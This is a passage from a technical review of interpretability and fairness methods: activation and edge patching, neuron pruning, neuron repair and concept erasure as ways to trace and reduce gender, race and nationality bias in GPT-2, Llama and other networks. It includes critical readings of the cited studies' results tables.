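The indirect effect is the part that passes through the unit, and the direct effect is the part that remains when the unit is held at its original value. Suppose that in the third run "he" rises to 5.6% and "she" falls to 20%. Then y is 0.28, double its original 0.14, and the indirect effect is 0.28 / 0.14 − 1 = 1. Ratios exaggerate the gap between this and the whole effect of 93, since fewer than seven such doublings in a row would produce the whole effect. Vig and colleagues repeated their analyses with other measures, including one based on differences in probability, and found similar results.

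The total effect measures how strongly gender information affects the pronoun GPT-2 predicts, and stereotypes account for only part of that. If GPT-2 had no preference after "nurse", y would start at 1, and changing the word to "man" would still give a total effect of about 12, because "he" is the right pronoun for a man.

Unlike information flow, these effects have a sign, so they can reveal paths that cancel. In the toy network from the first section, the total effect of changing x1 from 0 to 1 is zero (using differences instead of ratios), but the indirect effect through h1 is −0.8 and the direct effect, which runs through h2, is +0.8. Cutting h1 alone would therefore open a gap.

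### How concentrated the effects were in GPT-2

The main dataset combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions, giving 2,873 examples. The average total effect was 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the effect comes from training. It was larger for professions that people rate as more strongly gendered, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 across models.

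Changing a tiny fraction of the neurons matched the effect of changing all of them. Most of the top neurons were in the word-embedding layer, where each word enters the model as a vector, and in the first layer after it. This is less surprising given that Vig and colleagues changed activations at the position of the profession, where copying the entire embedding amounts to replacing "nurse" with "man". A smaller rise in the middle layers is better evidence of where the model processes gender.

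To study attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could continue with "was caring", implying that "she" is the nurse, or "was screaming", implying that she is the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and copied a head's attention weights, which determine how much the last word draws on each earlier word, from the changed sentence into the original. The total effects were much smaller than for professions, at 0.25 in small GPT-2 and 1.05 in the largest version on one of the two datasets. Changing ten of small GPT-2's 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them, and the first six selected were in layers 4 and 5.

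The other 134 heads may still matter, because many heads reduced the effect and the figure for all 144 is a net total in which some contributions cancel. The heads worked largely independently, since the sum of their separate effects differed from the effect of changing them all together by at most about 11%.

Vig and colleagues found similar patterns in two other models that predict the next word, Transformer-XL and XLNet, and weaker ones in three models that fill in missing words, including BERT. All these models are now old and small, and pronouns are a narrow test of bias.

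### Patching edges and features

This copying step is the activation patching described earlier. It can target a neuron, a head, a whole layer, or an edge, which is the connection from one component to a later one that reads its output from the residual stream. Patching an edge changes only what that later component receives. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) counted 32,491 candidate edges in small GPT-2 and 542,257 in Meta's Llama 2 7B.

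Edge attribution patching avoids testing them one by one. It needs one run on the original input, one on a "corrupted" input in which another word replaces the one that matters, and one backward pass to compute derivatives. Each edge then gets the score

|slope × (sender's activation on the original input − sender's activation on the corrupted input)|,

where the slope is the derivative of the bias measure with respect to what the receiving component reads. For vectors, the multiplication is a dot product. The score estimates the effect of patching the edge by assuming that the model responds in a straight line. This is the same shortcut as in prediction sensitivity, and it fails in the same way when the response bends between the two inputs.

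Neurons are awkward units to trace, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, that networks represent more features than they have neurons by storing them as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small extra network, trained on one layer's activations while the language model itself stays fixed, that rewrites an activation vector x as a weighted sum of learned directions:

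x ≈ a₁·f₁ + a₂·f₂ + a₃·f₃ + …

There are far more directions f than numbers in x, but training pushes most of the weights a to zero for any given input, so each direction tends to represent something more specific than a neuron does. Researchers can patch or remove a feature like any other component. For example, Shan and Mueller report in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* that removing selected features from Gemma 2 9B reduced stereotypes without harming the model's ability to recognize demographic groups.

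### Edges that change with wording and training

*Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) applied edge attribution to two versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2. The models completed sentences such as "Afghan people are so" for 224 nationalities and, to test gender, sentences such as "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" for 320 professions. The corrupted inputs replaced the nationality with "Emirati" and the profession with "broadcaster", for which the models showed little bias.

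They conclude that bias is concentrated in a few edges and layers, but their results support this only loosely. Lowering the bias measure by more than 90% took up to 40% of the top edges in small GPT-2 and Llama 2, and 60% in large GPT-2. In Llama 2, the important edges were spread over layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31. The measure they settled on adds up only the probabilities of positive (or male) words among the ten most likely next words, so it also falls if the model becomes less positive about everyone, even if the gap between groups stays the same.

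Which edges mattered most depended on the wording. Adding "As expected," to the start of "Afghan people are so" barely changes the meaning, yet the two sentences shared few of their top edges. For gender, though, a sentence about a mistake and one about a miracle had substantial overlap in their top edges. Nationality and gender shared almost no top edges in any of the models.

Chandna and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to nationality bias. They report that the bias stayed the same, but the set of important edges changed noticeably in both small and large models. If so, a list of edges compiled before a routine update may be wrong afterwards, even if tests of the model's output show no change in bias.

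Finally, they replaced the activations on the top edges with those from the corrupted input, using 400 edges in small GPT-2, 1,000 in large GPT-2 and 3,000 in Llama 2. They also tested the altered models on judging whether sentences are grammatical and on recognising names of people, places and organisations. Each cell gives the percentage change in bias, then in grammar judgement, then in name recognition:

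| Sentence type | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Afghan people are so" | −36 / −23 / −20 | +9 / −3 / −6 | −9 / −2 / 0 |
| "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −30 / −18 / −13 | −71 / −5 / −3 | −35 / 0 / 0 |
| "The doctor did a mistake…" | −22 / −1 / −3 | −3 / −6 / 0 | −29 / −6 / −6 |
| "The doctor did a miracle…" | −20 / −3 / −3 | −1 / −10 / −1 | −25 / −7 / −4 |

The table gives only mixed support for the fundamental trade-off that Chandna and colleagues see between removing bias and keeping other abilities. In one Llama 2 case, bias fell by 35% with almost no loss of other abilities, while in large GPT-2 the gender edits harmed grammar judgement more than they reduced bias. In the same GPT-2 model, bias rose by 9% for one nationality sentence and fell by 71% for the other, so testing a single phrasing could suggest either that the method increases bias or that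 it works very well.

Prama and colleagues asked similar questions in October 2026 about "us versus them" bias, the tendency to continue sentences about "we" more positively than those about "they". This bias concerns how a prompt frames a group more than any one protected attribute, though their 660 prompts covered 165 identities, including religious, ethnic and gender ones. They added Llama 3 8B to the models Chandna and colleagues had used, and scored continuations with a list of words people had rated for happiness.

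They also included a control that makes the results easier to interpret, patching equally many randomly chosen edges. The table gives the reduction in measured bias from patching the top 1% of edges:

| Model | Top-ranked edges | Random edges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-2 large | 14.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.4% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.6% | 9.9% |

The top-ranked edges clearly matter more than average. But most of the bias remained in every model, and both kinds of patching made the models worse at judging grammar, commonsense reasoning and especially predicting ordinary text. Prama and colleagues acknowledge that part of the reduction in bias may therefore come from general damage to the models.

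They describe the bias as sparse, partly because removing the top 5% of edges lowered the attribution score by 90% or more in most cases. But they had used that same score to rank the edges. In another test they kept only the 30 best edges. With their preferred settings, the result differed from the full model's bias score by 61% to 86% of that score, so 30 edges reproduce little of the behaviour.

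Fine-tuning on Shakespeare again changed which edges ranked highest. In small GPT-2, 88% to 92% of the top 300 edges stayed the same. In Llama 3 about half did, and in Llama 2 only 2% of the edges for positivity about "us" did. After fine-tuning meant to reduce the bias, 98% of small GPT-2's top edges were unchanged, so training can alter a behaviour with little change to the list of edges behind it. These overlaps may overstate the instability in larger models, because 300 edges are a tiny share of half a million and small changes in score can change which edges make the list.

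The two studies also locate bias in different layers of the same models. In small GPT-2, Chandna and colleagues found the important edges in layers 2 to 6, while Prama and colleagues found that they peaked around layers 8 and 9. In Llama 2, Prama and colleagues found most of them between layers 16 and 23, a range that does not appear in Chandna and colleagues' results. The studies used different kinds of bias, sentences and measures, so both results could be right, but the location of bias in a model on one task does not carry over to another.

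### Gender and race in medical models

In a more realistic test, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, 2025) asked four open models to write short descriptions of patients with particular diseases. The models exaggerated real differences between groups. For example, 94% of the multiple sclerosis patients OLMo 7B described were women, compared with about 76% of actual patients in the US.

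To find where the model stores the patient's gender, Ahsan and colleagues ran it on "The patient is Male", took one MLP layer's output at the word "Male", and inserted that output at the name of the disease in another prompt. In OLMo 7B, layer 18 worked best. Inserting the output unchanged didn't alter the patient's gender, but multiplying it by two or more made every patient male. The rest of the description stayed much the same, and the text was about as fluent as before, as measured by a separate language model.

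For race, they inserted activations for each of three target races in the same way and averaged the results. The table shows, for the other three models, how many patients had the intended gender or race after patching. Before patching, 2% to 10% of the patients in the gender tests were male.

| Attribute | Model and disease | One layer | One layer, amplified | Several neighbouring layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
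| Gender | Llama 3.1 8B, multiple sclerosis | 23% | 100% | |
| Gender | Gemma 2 9B, multiple sclerosis | 83% | 85% | |
| Gender | OLMo 2 32B, multiple sclerosis | 96% | 96% | |
| Race | Llama 3.1 8B, hepatitis B | 16% | 66% | 96% |
| Race | Gemma 2 9B, sarcoidosis | 23% | 24% | 91% |
| Race | OLMo 2 32B, hepatitis B | 26% | 24% | 78% |
| Race | OLMo 2 32B, sarcoidosis | 6% | 8% | 76% |

A single layer was usually enough to control gender, but race generally required several at once. In OLMo 7B, patching worked best when it included the five layers on either side of the chosen one, and information about race appeared both in an early layer and in the middle of the model. The results for gender and race are not fully comparable, because gender had two values in these tests and race had at least four.

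The gender signal also carried over from one topic to another. Ahsan and colleagues took OLMo 7B's activation for the word "prostate" from a prompt about prostate cancer and inserted it into sentences about jobs, such as "The nurse was fired because". With enough amplification, it changed the pronoun from "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 test sentences. A disease name can therefore supply the gender signal without any explicit mention of sex. Patching demographic signals could also change the models' answers to clinical questions, such as whether a patient with anxiety is at risk of depression.

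Doubling an activation may make it stronger than anything the model produces at that position by itself. These results therefore show that the later layers respond to a gender signal there, but not that the model normally relies on that signal when it writes about a patient.

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) looked for individual neurons that represent race in Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a probe to predict race from the last layer's representation, then selected neurons in the final four MLP layers whose outputs pointed in the probe's direction. They selected one set using sentences in clinical notes that state the patient's race, and another using sentences that only hint at it, for example by mentioning an interpreter. The hints led to different associations from the explicit statements. With the hints, the probe's direction for White patients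 pointed towards words such as "Russian" and "Moscow", because Russian was the most common language among White patients in that data.

Hu and colleagues then asked the models to infer race from hints alone. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. To test whether the selected neurons caused such errors, they pushed the neurons' activations to strongly negative values on the misclassified cases. Doing this to the neurons found from explicit statements of race eliminated the original wrong label in all three models and raised the rate of correct answers to 100% in Qwen, 75% in Mistral and about 80% in Llama. Intervening on the neurons found from hints had a weaker effect, even though they were the more active set in Llama for the label "Asian". Stronger interventions made the models unstable, and at the highest setting 63% of Qwen's answers were unusable.

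The high success rates partly reflect the task. The models had to name a race, and neurons near the output that promote the word "Asian" obviously affect that answer. Suppressing "Asian" leaves only two options. Qwen and Mistral also made only 27 and 16 errors of the relevant kind. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the same neurons influence a diagnosis or a treatment, which matters more for fairness.

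### Is a component found by patching the only route?

Patching can show that a component is able to change the answer, but the answer may also depend on other components. For example, suppose two units, h1 and h2, both copy Z, and a later unit combines them in one of three ways. The middle column below shows the result of inserting h1's activation from a run with Z = 1 into a run with Z = 0, and the last column shows the result of doing the reverse.

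| Output | Total effect of Z | Insert h1 = 1 when Z = 0 | Insert h1 = 0 when Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of h1 and h2 | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 if either unit is on | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 only if both units are on | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the second row, inserting h1 produces the entire effect, but removing its signal when Z = 1 does nothing because h2 serves as a backup. Insertion alone therefore makes h1 look like the only route. In the third row, inserting h1 does nothing, although the effect depends on it completely. Edge attribution can miss backups altogether. If the "either" unit computes min(1, h1 + h2), the sum is 2 when Z = 1, so small changes in h1 or h2 don't affect the output and both edges score zero.

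The direct effect can help check for backups because it measures the effect that remains when the component is held fixed. In the second row, the direct and indirect effects of changing Z from 0 to 1 are both 1, so they add up to twice the total effect. Vig and colleagues found that the two approximately added up to the total in GPT-2, which is some evidence against large backups in that model. But a component with a very small indirect effect would pass this check anyway.

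Vig et al. and Ahsan et al. inserted a signal, so their results mainly show which components are sufficient to change the answer. The edge studies instead removed a signal, and most of the bias usually survived, as one would expect if other routes also carry the signal. Hu et al. altered the neurons linked to indirect hints and likewise suggest that other parts of the network partly compensated. They did not trace which parts, so this explanation fits the result but is unconfirmed.

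Patching also misses components that control the attribute's influence without carrying it. In the earlier gate example, changing Z doesn't change the gate W, so copying W's activation between the two runs has no effect. W's indirect effect is therefore zero, even though removing W doubled the gap. Finding W requires changing it directly or comparing many inputs on which it differs.

The results also apply only to the sentences tested. Adding two words to "Afghan people are so" changed most of the important edges, and the wording in a hospital's notes or a lender's files varies far more than that. An engineer who wants to cut a route would therefore have to trace it on text like the model's real inputs, patch in both directions, and repeat the tracing after the cut and after every later round of training.

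## Does removing neurons or paths make predictions depend less on the attribute?

Once tracing has identified suspect neurons, an engineer can switch them off, change their weights or retrain the network around them. Several teams have tried this, and the gap between groups often shrank. But damage to a network can shrink the gap too. Suppose a lender's network approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and an edit turns half of all approvals into rejections at random. The approval rates fall to 30% and 20%, which halves the demographic parity gap, although the network relies on the attribute just as much as before.

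To rule this out, researchers need to measure accuracy as well as the gap, and repeat the edit on the same number of randomly chosen neurons, as Prama and colleagues did with edges. Few of the studies below include such a control.

### Ranking neurons by their effect on unfairness

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, introduced CARE, which adjusts the weights of selected neurons without deleting any. For fairness, they applied it to small classifiers with about 140 neurons each:

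1. Hold one hidden neuron at a fixed activation. Feed in many pairs of people who differ only in the protected attribute, and average the absolute difference in the network's score for the favourable outcome. This average is the neuron's score.
2. Repeat this for every hidden neuron, and select the 10% with the highest scores.
3. Search for better weights for these neurons with particle swarm optimisation. Twenty candidate sets of weights move in small steps, each towards the best set it has found so far and the best that any of them has found.
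4. Stop when the gap falls to 1 percentage point, when ten rounds in a row bring no improvement, or after 100 rounds.

The search minimises

(1 − α) · U + α · (1 − accuracy),

where U is the share of sampled people whose prediction changes when only their attribute changes, and α determines how much accuracy counts.

Sun and colleagues report that CARE reduced the demographic parity gap by 61.9% on average. They also ran the same search on equally many randomly chosen neurons. The table gives gaps and accuracy losses in percentage points:

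| Data and attribute | Gap before | Gap after CARE | Reduction, CARE | Reduction, random neurons | Accuracy lost, CARE | Accuracy lost, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 4.3 | 1.2 | 72% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 14.2 |
| Adult, age | 3.3 | 2.3 | 31% | 99.9% | 2.2 | 10.2 |
| Adult, gender | 1.3 | 0.7 | 46% | 74% | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| German Credit, age | 6.6 | 0.05 | 99% | 43% | 0 | 12.0 |
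| German Credit, gender | 5.2 | 3.7 | 28% | 60% | 0 | 19.0 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 5.4 | 0.3 | 95% | 66% | 1.3 | 4.3 |

Choosing neurons at random closed about 74% of the gap on average, more than CARE's own selection, but lowered accuracy much more. CARE's ranking therefore helped mainly to preserve accuracy, and it reduced the gap more than random selection in only two of the six cases. The German Credit network had an accuracy of 100% before and after the repair, which suggests that it had memorised the test examples.

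The scoring rule may partly explain this result. A neuron held at a fixed value can't pass the attribute on, so if the attribute reached the output only through one neuron, fixing that neuron would reduce the difference within every pair to zero and give it the lowest possible score. High scores go to neurons whose value makes the rest of the network more sensitive to the attribute, like the gate in the earlier example. Adjusting a gate can help, but the ranking is a poor guide to which neurons carry the attribute.

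Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis*, used a similar score and called a neuron responsible if holding its value constant left the network more unfair than normal. By that standard, 9.6% of neurons were responsible for the gap between age groups on German Credit, and 86.3% for the gap by gender and race on the recidivism dataset COMPAS. Selecting a fixed 10% of neurons would miss most of the responsible ones in the COMPAS network.

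CARE's test also provides little information about proxies, because Sun and colleagues sampled inputs as if the features were independent. No feature can then stand in for the attribute, so any gap must come from the attribute's own column. A network without that column would score zero even if it relied heavily on proxies.

### Searching for combinations of neurons

Scoring neurons one at a time ignores how they interact. Dasu, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *NeuFAIR*, instead searched for a set of neurons to switch off in a finished network, without retraining it. The search starts from a random set, then adds or removes one neuron at a time. Each set s has a cost,

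cost(s) = EOD(s) + 3 · EOD(original) · P(s),

where EOD is the equalized odds gap and P(s) is 1 if the F1 score falls below 98% of its original value, and 0 otherwise. The search always accepts a change that lowers the cost. It sometimes accepts one that raises it, with a probability that falls over time, so that it can escape from a set that is merely better than its neighbours. This technique is called simulated annealing. After an hour, the team kept the cheapest set, which could contain from two neurons up to a limit of roughly 20% to 40% of the hidden neurons.

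They repeated this for ten trained copies of each network. The table gives the average equalized odds gap in percentage points. All figures except those in the third column are for data that the search had not used.

| Data and attribute | Gap before | Gap after, on the search data | Gap after | Gap after random walk | F1 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 11.6 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 0.667 / 0.652 |
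| Adult, race | 8.3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.667 / 0.656 |
| COMPAS, sex | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.967 / 0.954 |
| COMPAS, race | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.967 / 0.954 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 14.7 | 0.9 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 0.553 / 0.537 |
| Credit default, sex | 9.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 0.530 / 0.519 |
| Medical expenditure, race | 20.6 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 9.9 | 0.533 / 0.507 |

The largest relative reduction, 69%, was for credit default. But much of the improvement on the search data did not carry over to new data. For Bank Marketing, the search found sets that nearly eliminated the gap on the search data but only halved it on new data. For sex on COMPAS, where the gap was already small, the repair made five of the ten networks worse.

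Accuracy rose on the last three datasets because the edited networks gave fewer positive predictions, and most people in these datasets belong to the negative class. On Bank Marketing, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.8%, but a model that always predicted that the customer won't subscribe would score 88%. Part of the smaller gap may therefore come from fewer positive predictions for everyone, as in the lender example. The limit on F1 restricts this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

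Dasu and colleagues did not compare their sets with random sets of the same size. Their random walk moves between sets regardless of how they score, but it still keeps the best one it visits, so it is a cruder search rather than a random control. It did nearly as well as simulated annealing, which suggests that trying many sets matters more than how the search moves between them.

The team came closer to a control by testing all 43 million ways of switching off four to nine of the 32 hidden neurons in a small Adult network. In five trained copies, between 93% and 99.8% of these sets pushed F1 below the limit, and at most 0.1% came close to the best result. Switching off neurons at random would therefore usually lower F1 too much, but these counts don't measure how much it would reduce the gap. Switching off a single neuron had little effect, and even the most influential one lowered the medical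 expenditure gap only from 20.6 to 19.2 points.

### Retraining on people with rare paths

In *FAIRNEURON*, Gao, Zhai and colleagues (2022) used a network's paths to decide how to retrain it. They assumed that only a small share of the paths rely on the protected attribute, because otherwise the network would be inaccurate for everyone.

The method traces each training example backwards from the output. At each neuron, it ranks the incoming connections by contribution, which is the weight multiplied by the difference between the sending neuron's activation and its average. It follows the connections with the largest contributions until together they account for a set share of the neuron's value, then repeats the step one layer earlier. Paths that few examples activate are called "conflict paths".

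In the paper's illustration, 25 of 40 people activate path A, ten activate B, three activate C and two activate D. The cutoff is 30% of the most common path's count, or 7.5 people, so C and D are conflict paths. The network then retrains with dropout on the five people who activate C or D, and trains as usual on the other 35. Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step, which pushes the network to rely on a wider range of features.

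Nothing in this selection uses the protected attribute. A path can be rare because it reflects bias, but also because a few people have an unusual and perfectly relevant combination of features. The results on three datasets were mixed:

| Data and attribute | Demographic parity gap before and after | True-positive rate gap before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 7.9 / 2.0 | 10.2 / 3.1 | 83.9% / 83.2% |
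| German Credit, gender | 4.8 / 4.7 | 14.2 / 11.2 | 73.4% / 74.4% |
| COMPAS, race | 34.1 / 1.3 | 9.5 / 5.8 | 62.1% / 79.9% |

In the striking COMPAS result, accuracy also rose by 18 points, which Gao and colleagues attribute to less overfitting. The original network may have been badly trained. The original network's figures are identical to those they give for training with dropout on everyone, while ordinary training on everyone gave 57.5% accuracy and a gap of 73.3 points. Because the results depend so much on how the network is trained, it is hard to attribute the improvement to removing particular biased paths.

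They did test a random control, on what appears to be the same dataset, by applying dropout to an equal number of randomly chosen people. That left a gap of 32.5 points and an accuracy of 74.9%. The control is relevant because the paths only sort people into two groups, and path-based selection clearly beat it. They did not report this control for the other two datasets.

In the comparison with other methods, an adversarial training method closed the gap on German Credit, apparently by learning to give nearly everyone the same answer. Its demographic parity gap was 0.000, but the ratio between the groups' rates of positive predictions was infinite, so one group must have received none in at least one run.

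### Pruning to stop leakage

Pruning can also aim at what a probe can read from a network. *CutClean* does this for image classifiers, with privacy as the goal:

1. Attach a linear probe to the output of each block of layers.
2. Train the probes and the network in alternation. The probes learn to predict the private attribute, and the network learns its task while paying a penalty for the estimated mutual information between the probes' predictions and the attribute.
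3. Remove different shares of the channels (groups of units that apply the same filter across an image), starting with those whose weights are smallest, and briefly retrain with the same penalty.
4. Discard every version in which the last probe is still too accurate, with a limit of 65% for two-valued attributes. Among the rest, keep the one that does best on the task.

The method therefore uses the probes to decide how much to prune and the size of the weights to decide which channels to remove. The next table gives results on test images. The private attribute was a personal characteristic in the face photographs, the background in the bird photographs and the type of image corruption in the last dataset. Guessing the attribute at random would be right 50% of the time, or 10% for the type of corruption.

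| Task | Network | Task accuracy before and after | Probe accuracy before and after | Channels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | ResNet18 | 91.8% / 90.3% | 87.6% / 62.7% | 60% |
| Blond hair | Vision transformer | 90.2% / 84.7% | 86.9% / 61.7% | 50% |
| Heavy make-up | ResNet18 | 77.7% / 73.1% | 80.3% / 64.4% | 30% |
| Type of bird | ResNet18 | 88.8% / 86.6% | 89.0% / 64.6% | 20% |
| Corrupted objects | ResNet18 | 84.2% / 81.4% | 62.9% / 13.3% | 10% |

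The training penalty seems to account for most of the drop in probe accuracy. On the corrupted images, a version with the penalty and no pruning had a probe accuracy of 14.6%. For blond hair, the penalty alone lowered probe accuracy to 51% on validation images, compared with 63% for the finished ResNet18 on test images. At high pruning levels, the probe could even recover some of the information. The experiments don't include a comparison with random pruning, which would help separate the effects of the penalty and the pruning.

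These results also don't show whether decisions were unequal. The researchers balanced the data so that the private attribute was unrelated to the correct answer, and they measured only task accuracy and leakage to the last probe.

### Zeroing neurons in language models

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, looked for demographic bias in the MLP layers of three language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. In these layers, each neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the same input, so that one acts as a gate for the other:

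activation = SiLU(gate value) × content value,

where SiLU is a smoothed relative of ReLU. They recorded this product on pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "A [man/woman] approached the officer on the street. The officer assumed". A neuron's bias score is the absolute difference between its mean activations on the two prompts, averaged over all pairs in a category such as religion. They then set all incoming and outgoing weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero.

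To measure the effect, they used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Some questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is that nobody can tell, while others contain enough information to settle the matter. A positive bias score means that the answers lean towards the stereotype, a negative one that they lean against it, and zero is ideal. These are the scores for religion in English:

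| Model | Neurons zeroed | Bias, ambiguous questions | Bias, clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

Removing more neurons did not steadily reduce bias. In the smaller model, removing five neurons lowered bias on ambiguous questions but raised it on clear ones, while removing 40 raised it on both. Zeroing one set of five neurons made a story about a Black man and a police officer less violent, but made the neighbours hostile in a story about a Latino family.

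Martra and colleagues attribute this to the absolute value in the bias score. A neuron that pushes towards a stereotype gets the same score as one that pushes equally hard against it, so the selection includes both. The engineer who cut h1 in the toy network made the same mistake, because h1 separated the groups strongly but was offsetting another path's effect.

The edits barely affected other abilities. Llama 3.2 1B kept an average of 99.5% of its scores on five general benchmarks. But that average covers only edits to five or 20 neurons, so the effect of removing 40 on those scores is unknown. No test edited random neurons for comparison, so it is also unknown how much of the change in the bias scores would have followed any small edit.

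Selecting neurons that matter for one group but not the other may work better. In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B Instruct for advice about people with names associated with Black or white Americans, such as what price to offer. They scored each neuron by its activation times its outgoing weights, then removed neurons that ranked high for Black-associated names but not for white-associated ones. Average bias fell to nearly zero in the context used to choose the neurons, but by only about 40% when they chose neurons on financial decisions and tested their removal on commercial transactions. Removing neurons worked better than removing whole attention heads.

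In *Attention Pruning*, Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025) extended the search for combinations to attention heads. Testing a single combination on a large model takes minutes, so they trained a small network to predict how removing each combination would affect bias and the model's ability to predict ordinary text, then used those predictions to guide the search. Across six models, gender bias fell by up to 40%. Bias on race, nationality, sexual orientation and age also fell, by up to 65%.

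This broad transfer contrasts with the results of Ma and colleagues, but the measures differ. *Attention Pruning* adds up how far the toxicity of text about each subgroup is from the average across subgroups. If a model's text becomes half as toxic for every subgroup, this sum halves, so the broad improvement may partly reflect less toxic text overall.

### Why the percentages cannot be compared

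The five main methods change different things and measure success differently:

| Method | What it changes | What the reported result measures | Random control of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairNeuron | Training on selected people | Group gap | Random people, on one dataset |
| CARE | Weights of 10% of neurons | Group gap, with proxies excluded | Yes: larger reduction, much lower accuracy |
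| NeuFair | Switches off a set of neurons | Group gap in error rates | No |
| CutClean | Training penalty, then channels | Leakage to a linear probe | No |
| Fairness Pruning | Zeroes 1 to 40 neurons | Stereotyped answers | No |

Studies of the same dataset start from very different gaps. For gender on Adult, the demographic parity gap before any repair was 1.3 percentage points for Sun and colleagues, 7.9 for Gao and colleagues and 24.9 for Zhang and Sun. The networks differ, and Sun and colleagues' sampling leaves out proxies. CARE's 46% reduction in the gender gap amounts to 0.6 points, while NeuFair's 38% reduction for sex on the same dataset is 4.4 points, on a different measure. Percentages are harder still to interpret when a score changes sign. By the formula Martra and colleagues give for relative change, going from 3.84% to −1.67% is an improvement of 143%, although the model is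 now biased in the other direction.

None of the main results measures individual discrimination, the share of people whose prediction changes when only their attribute changes. CARE includes individual discrimination in its search, but the published reductions are for the group gap. Zhang and Sun show that one measure can't substitute for the other. They tested nine established fairness methods, none of which edits selected neurons, on ten combinations of dataset and attribute. The group gap grew in 18 of the 90 cases. Reweighing, which gives some training examples more weight than others, reduced the group gap in all ten combinations but increased individual discrimination in eight.

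The damaged toy network from the first section shows how this can happen. It passes any test that changes only Z, but has a gap of 0.8 between the groups. Adding 0.8 to the output of everyone in group A closes the gap, but two people with identical records then get different outputs if they belong to different groups.

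## How is an attribute erased from a layer's representation?

Editing individual neurons is awkward when many of them share the same information, so concept erasure transforms the whole list of numbers that a layer produces. After the transformation, a given kind of probe can no longer predict the protected attribute from that list. Most methods assume that the attribute lies along one or a few directions in the representation, but they differ in how they find those directions and what they replace them with.

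### Removing, setting or shifting a component

Suppose a layer produces two numbers per person, two groups are equally large, and the average representation is (2, 1) in group A and (0, 1) in group B. The averages differ only in the first number, so the direction that separates the groups is w = (1, 0). For any direction w of length 1, the dot product w·x measures how far a representation x extends along w. Subtracting that component is a projection:

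x′ = x − (w·x)w.

Here it sets everyone's first number to zero, and both averages become (0, 1). Interpretability researchers call this ablating the direction.

Setting everyone's first number to 1, the midpoint between the groups, also equalises the averages but changes the representation less. If everyone sits exactly at their group's average, zeroing moves group A by 2 and group B not at all, so the mean squared change is 2. Moving everyone to the midpoint changes each person's number by 1, for a mean squared change of 1. Variation within the groups adds the same amount to both figures, so the midpoint figure is always smaller. Using the midpoint also preserves the overall average that later layers receive, while zeroing lowers it. If the next layer multiplies the first number by 3, zeroing lowers its average result by 3, which can push people below a threshold for reasons unrelated to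 the gap between groups.

Affine concept editing is the general form of the midpoint version:

x′ = x − (w·x)w + (w·m)w,

where m is a chosen reference point, such as (1, 1) here. "Affine" means a linear map plus a constant. A hiring experiment covered later uses this operation.

Additive steering adds the same vector to everyone's representation, x′ = x + αw, with α setting the strength. It can make a model treat everyone as more typical of one group, but the distance between the groups stays the same. The table applies all three operations to the example:

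| Operation | Average in A | Average in B | Remaining difference | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Affine editing, m = (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Additive steering, α = −1 | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 2 | 1 |

### Iterative nullspace projection

Real representations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody knows in advance which direction carries the attribute. Early work on word vectors picked directions by hand, such as the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, learned the directions from labelled data instead, with a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

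1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute. For two groups, its weights form a single vector w.
2. Project every representation so that its component along w is zero. The classifier now gives everyone the same score. (The vectors with w·x = 0 make up the classifier's nullspace.)
3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the larger group.

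In a test on GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting whether a word was associated with men or women from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds reduced it to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions left it at 80.7%. Gender was therefore encoded in many directions that people had not thought to pick. After INLP, a small nonlinear network could still predict gender with 85% accuracy, as expected, because INLP targets only linear classifiers.

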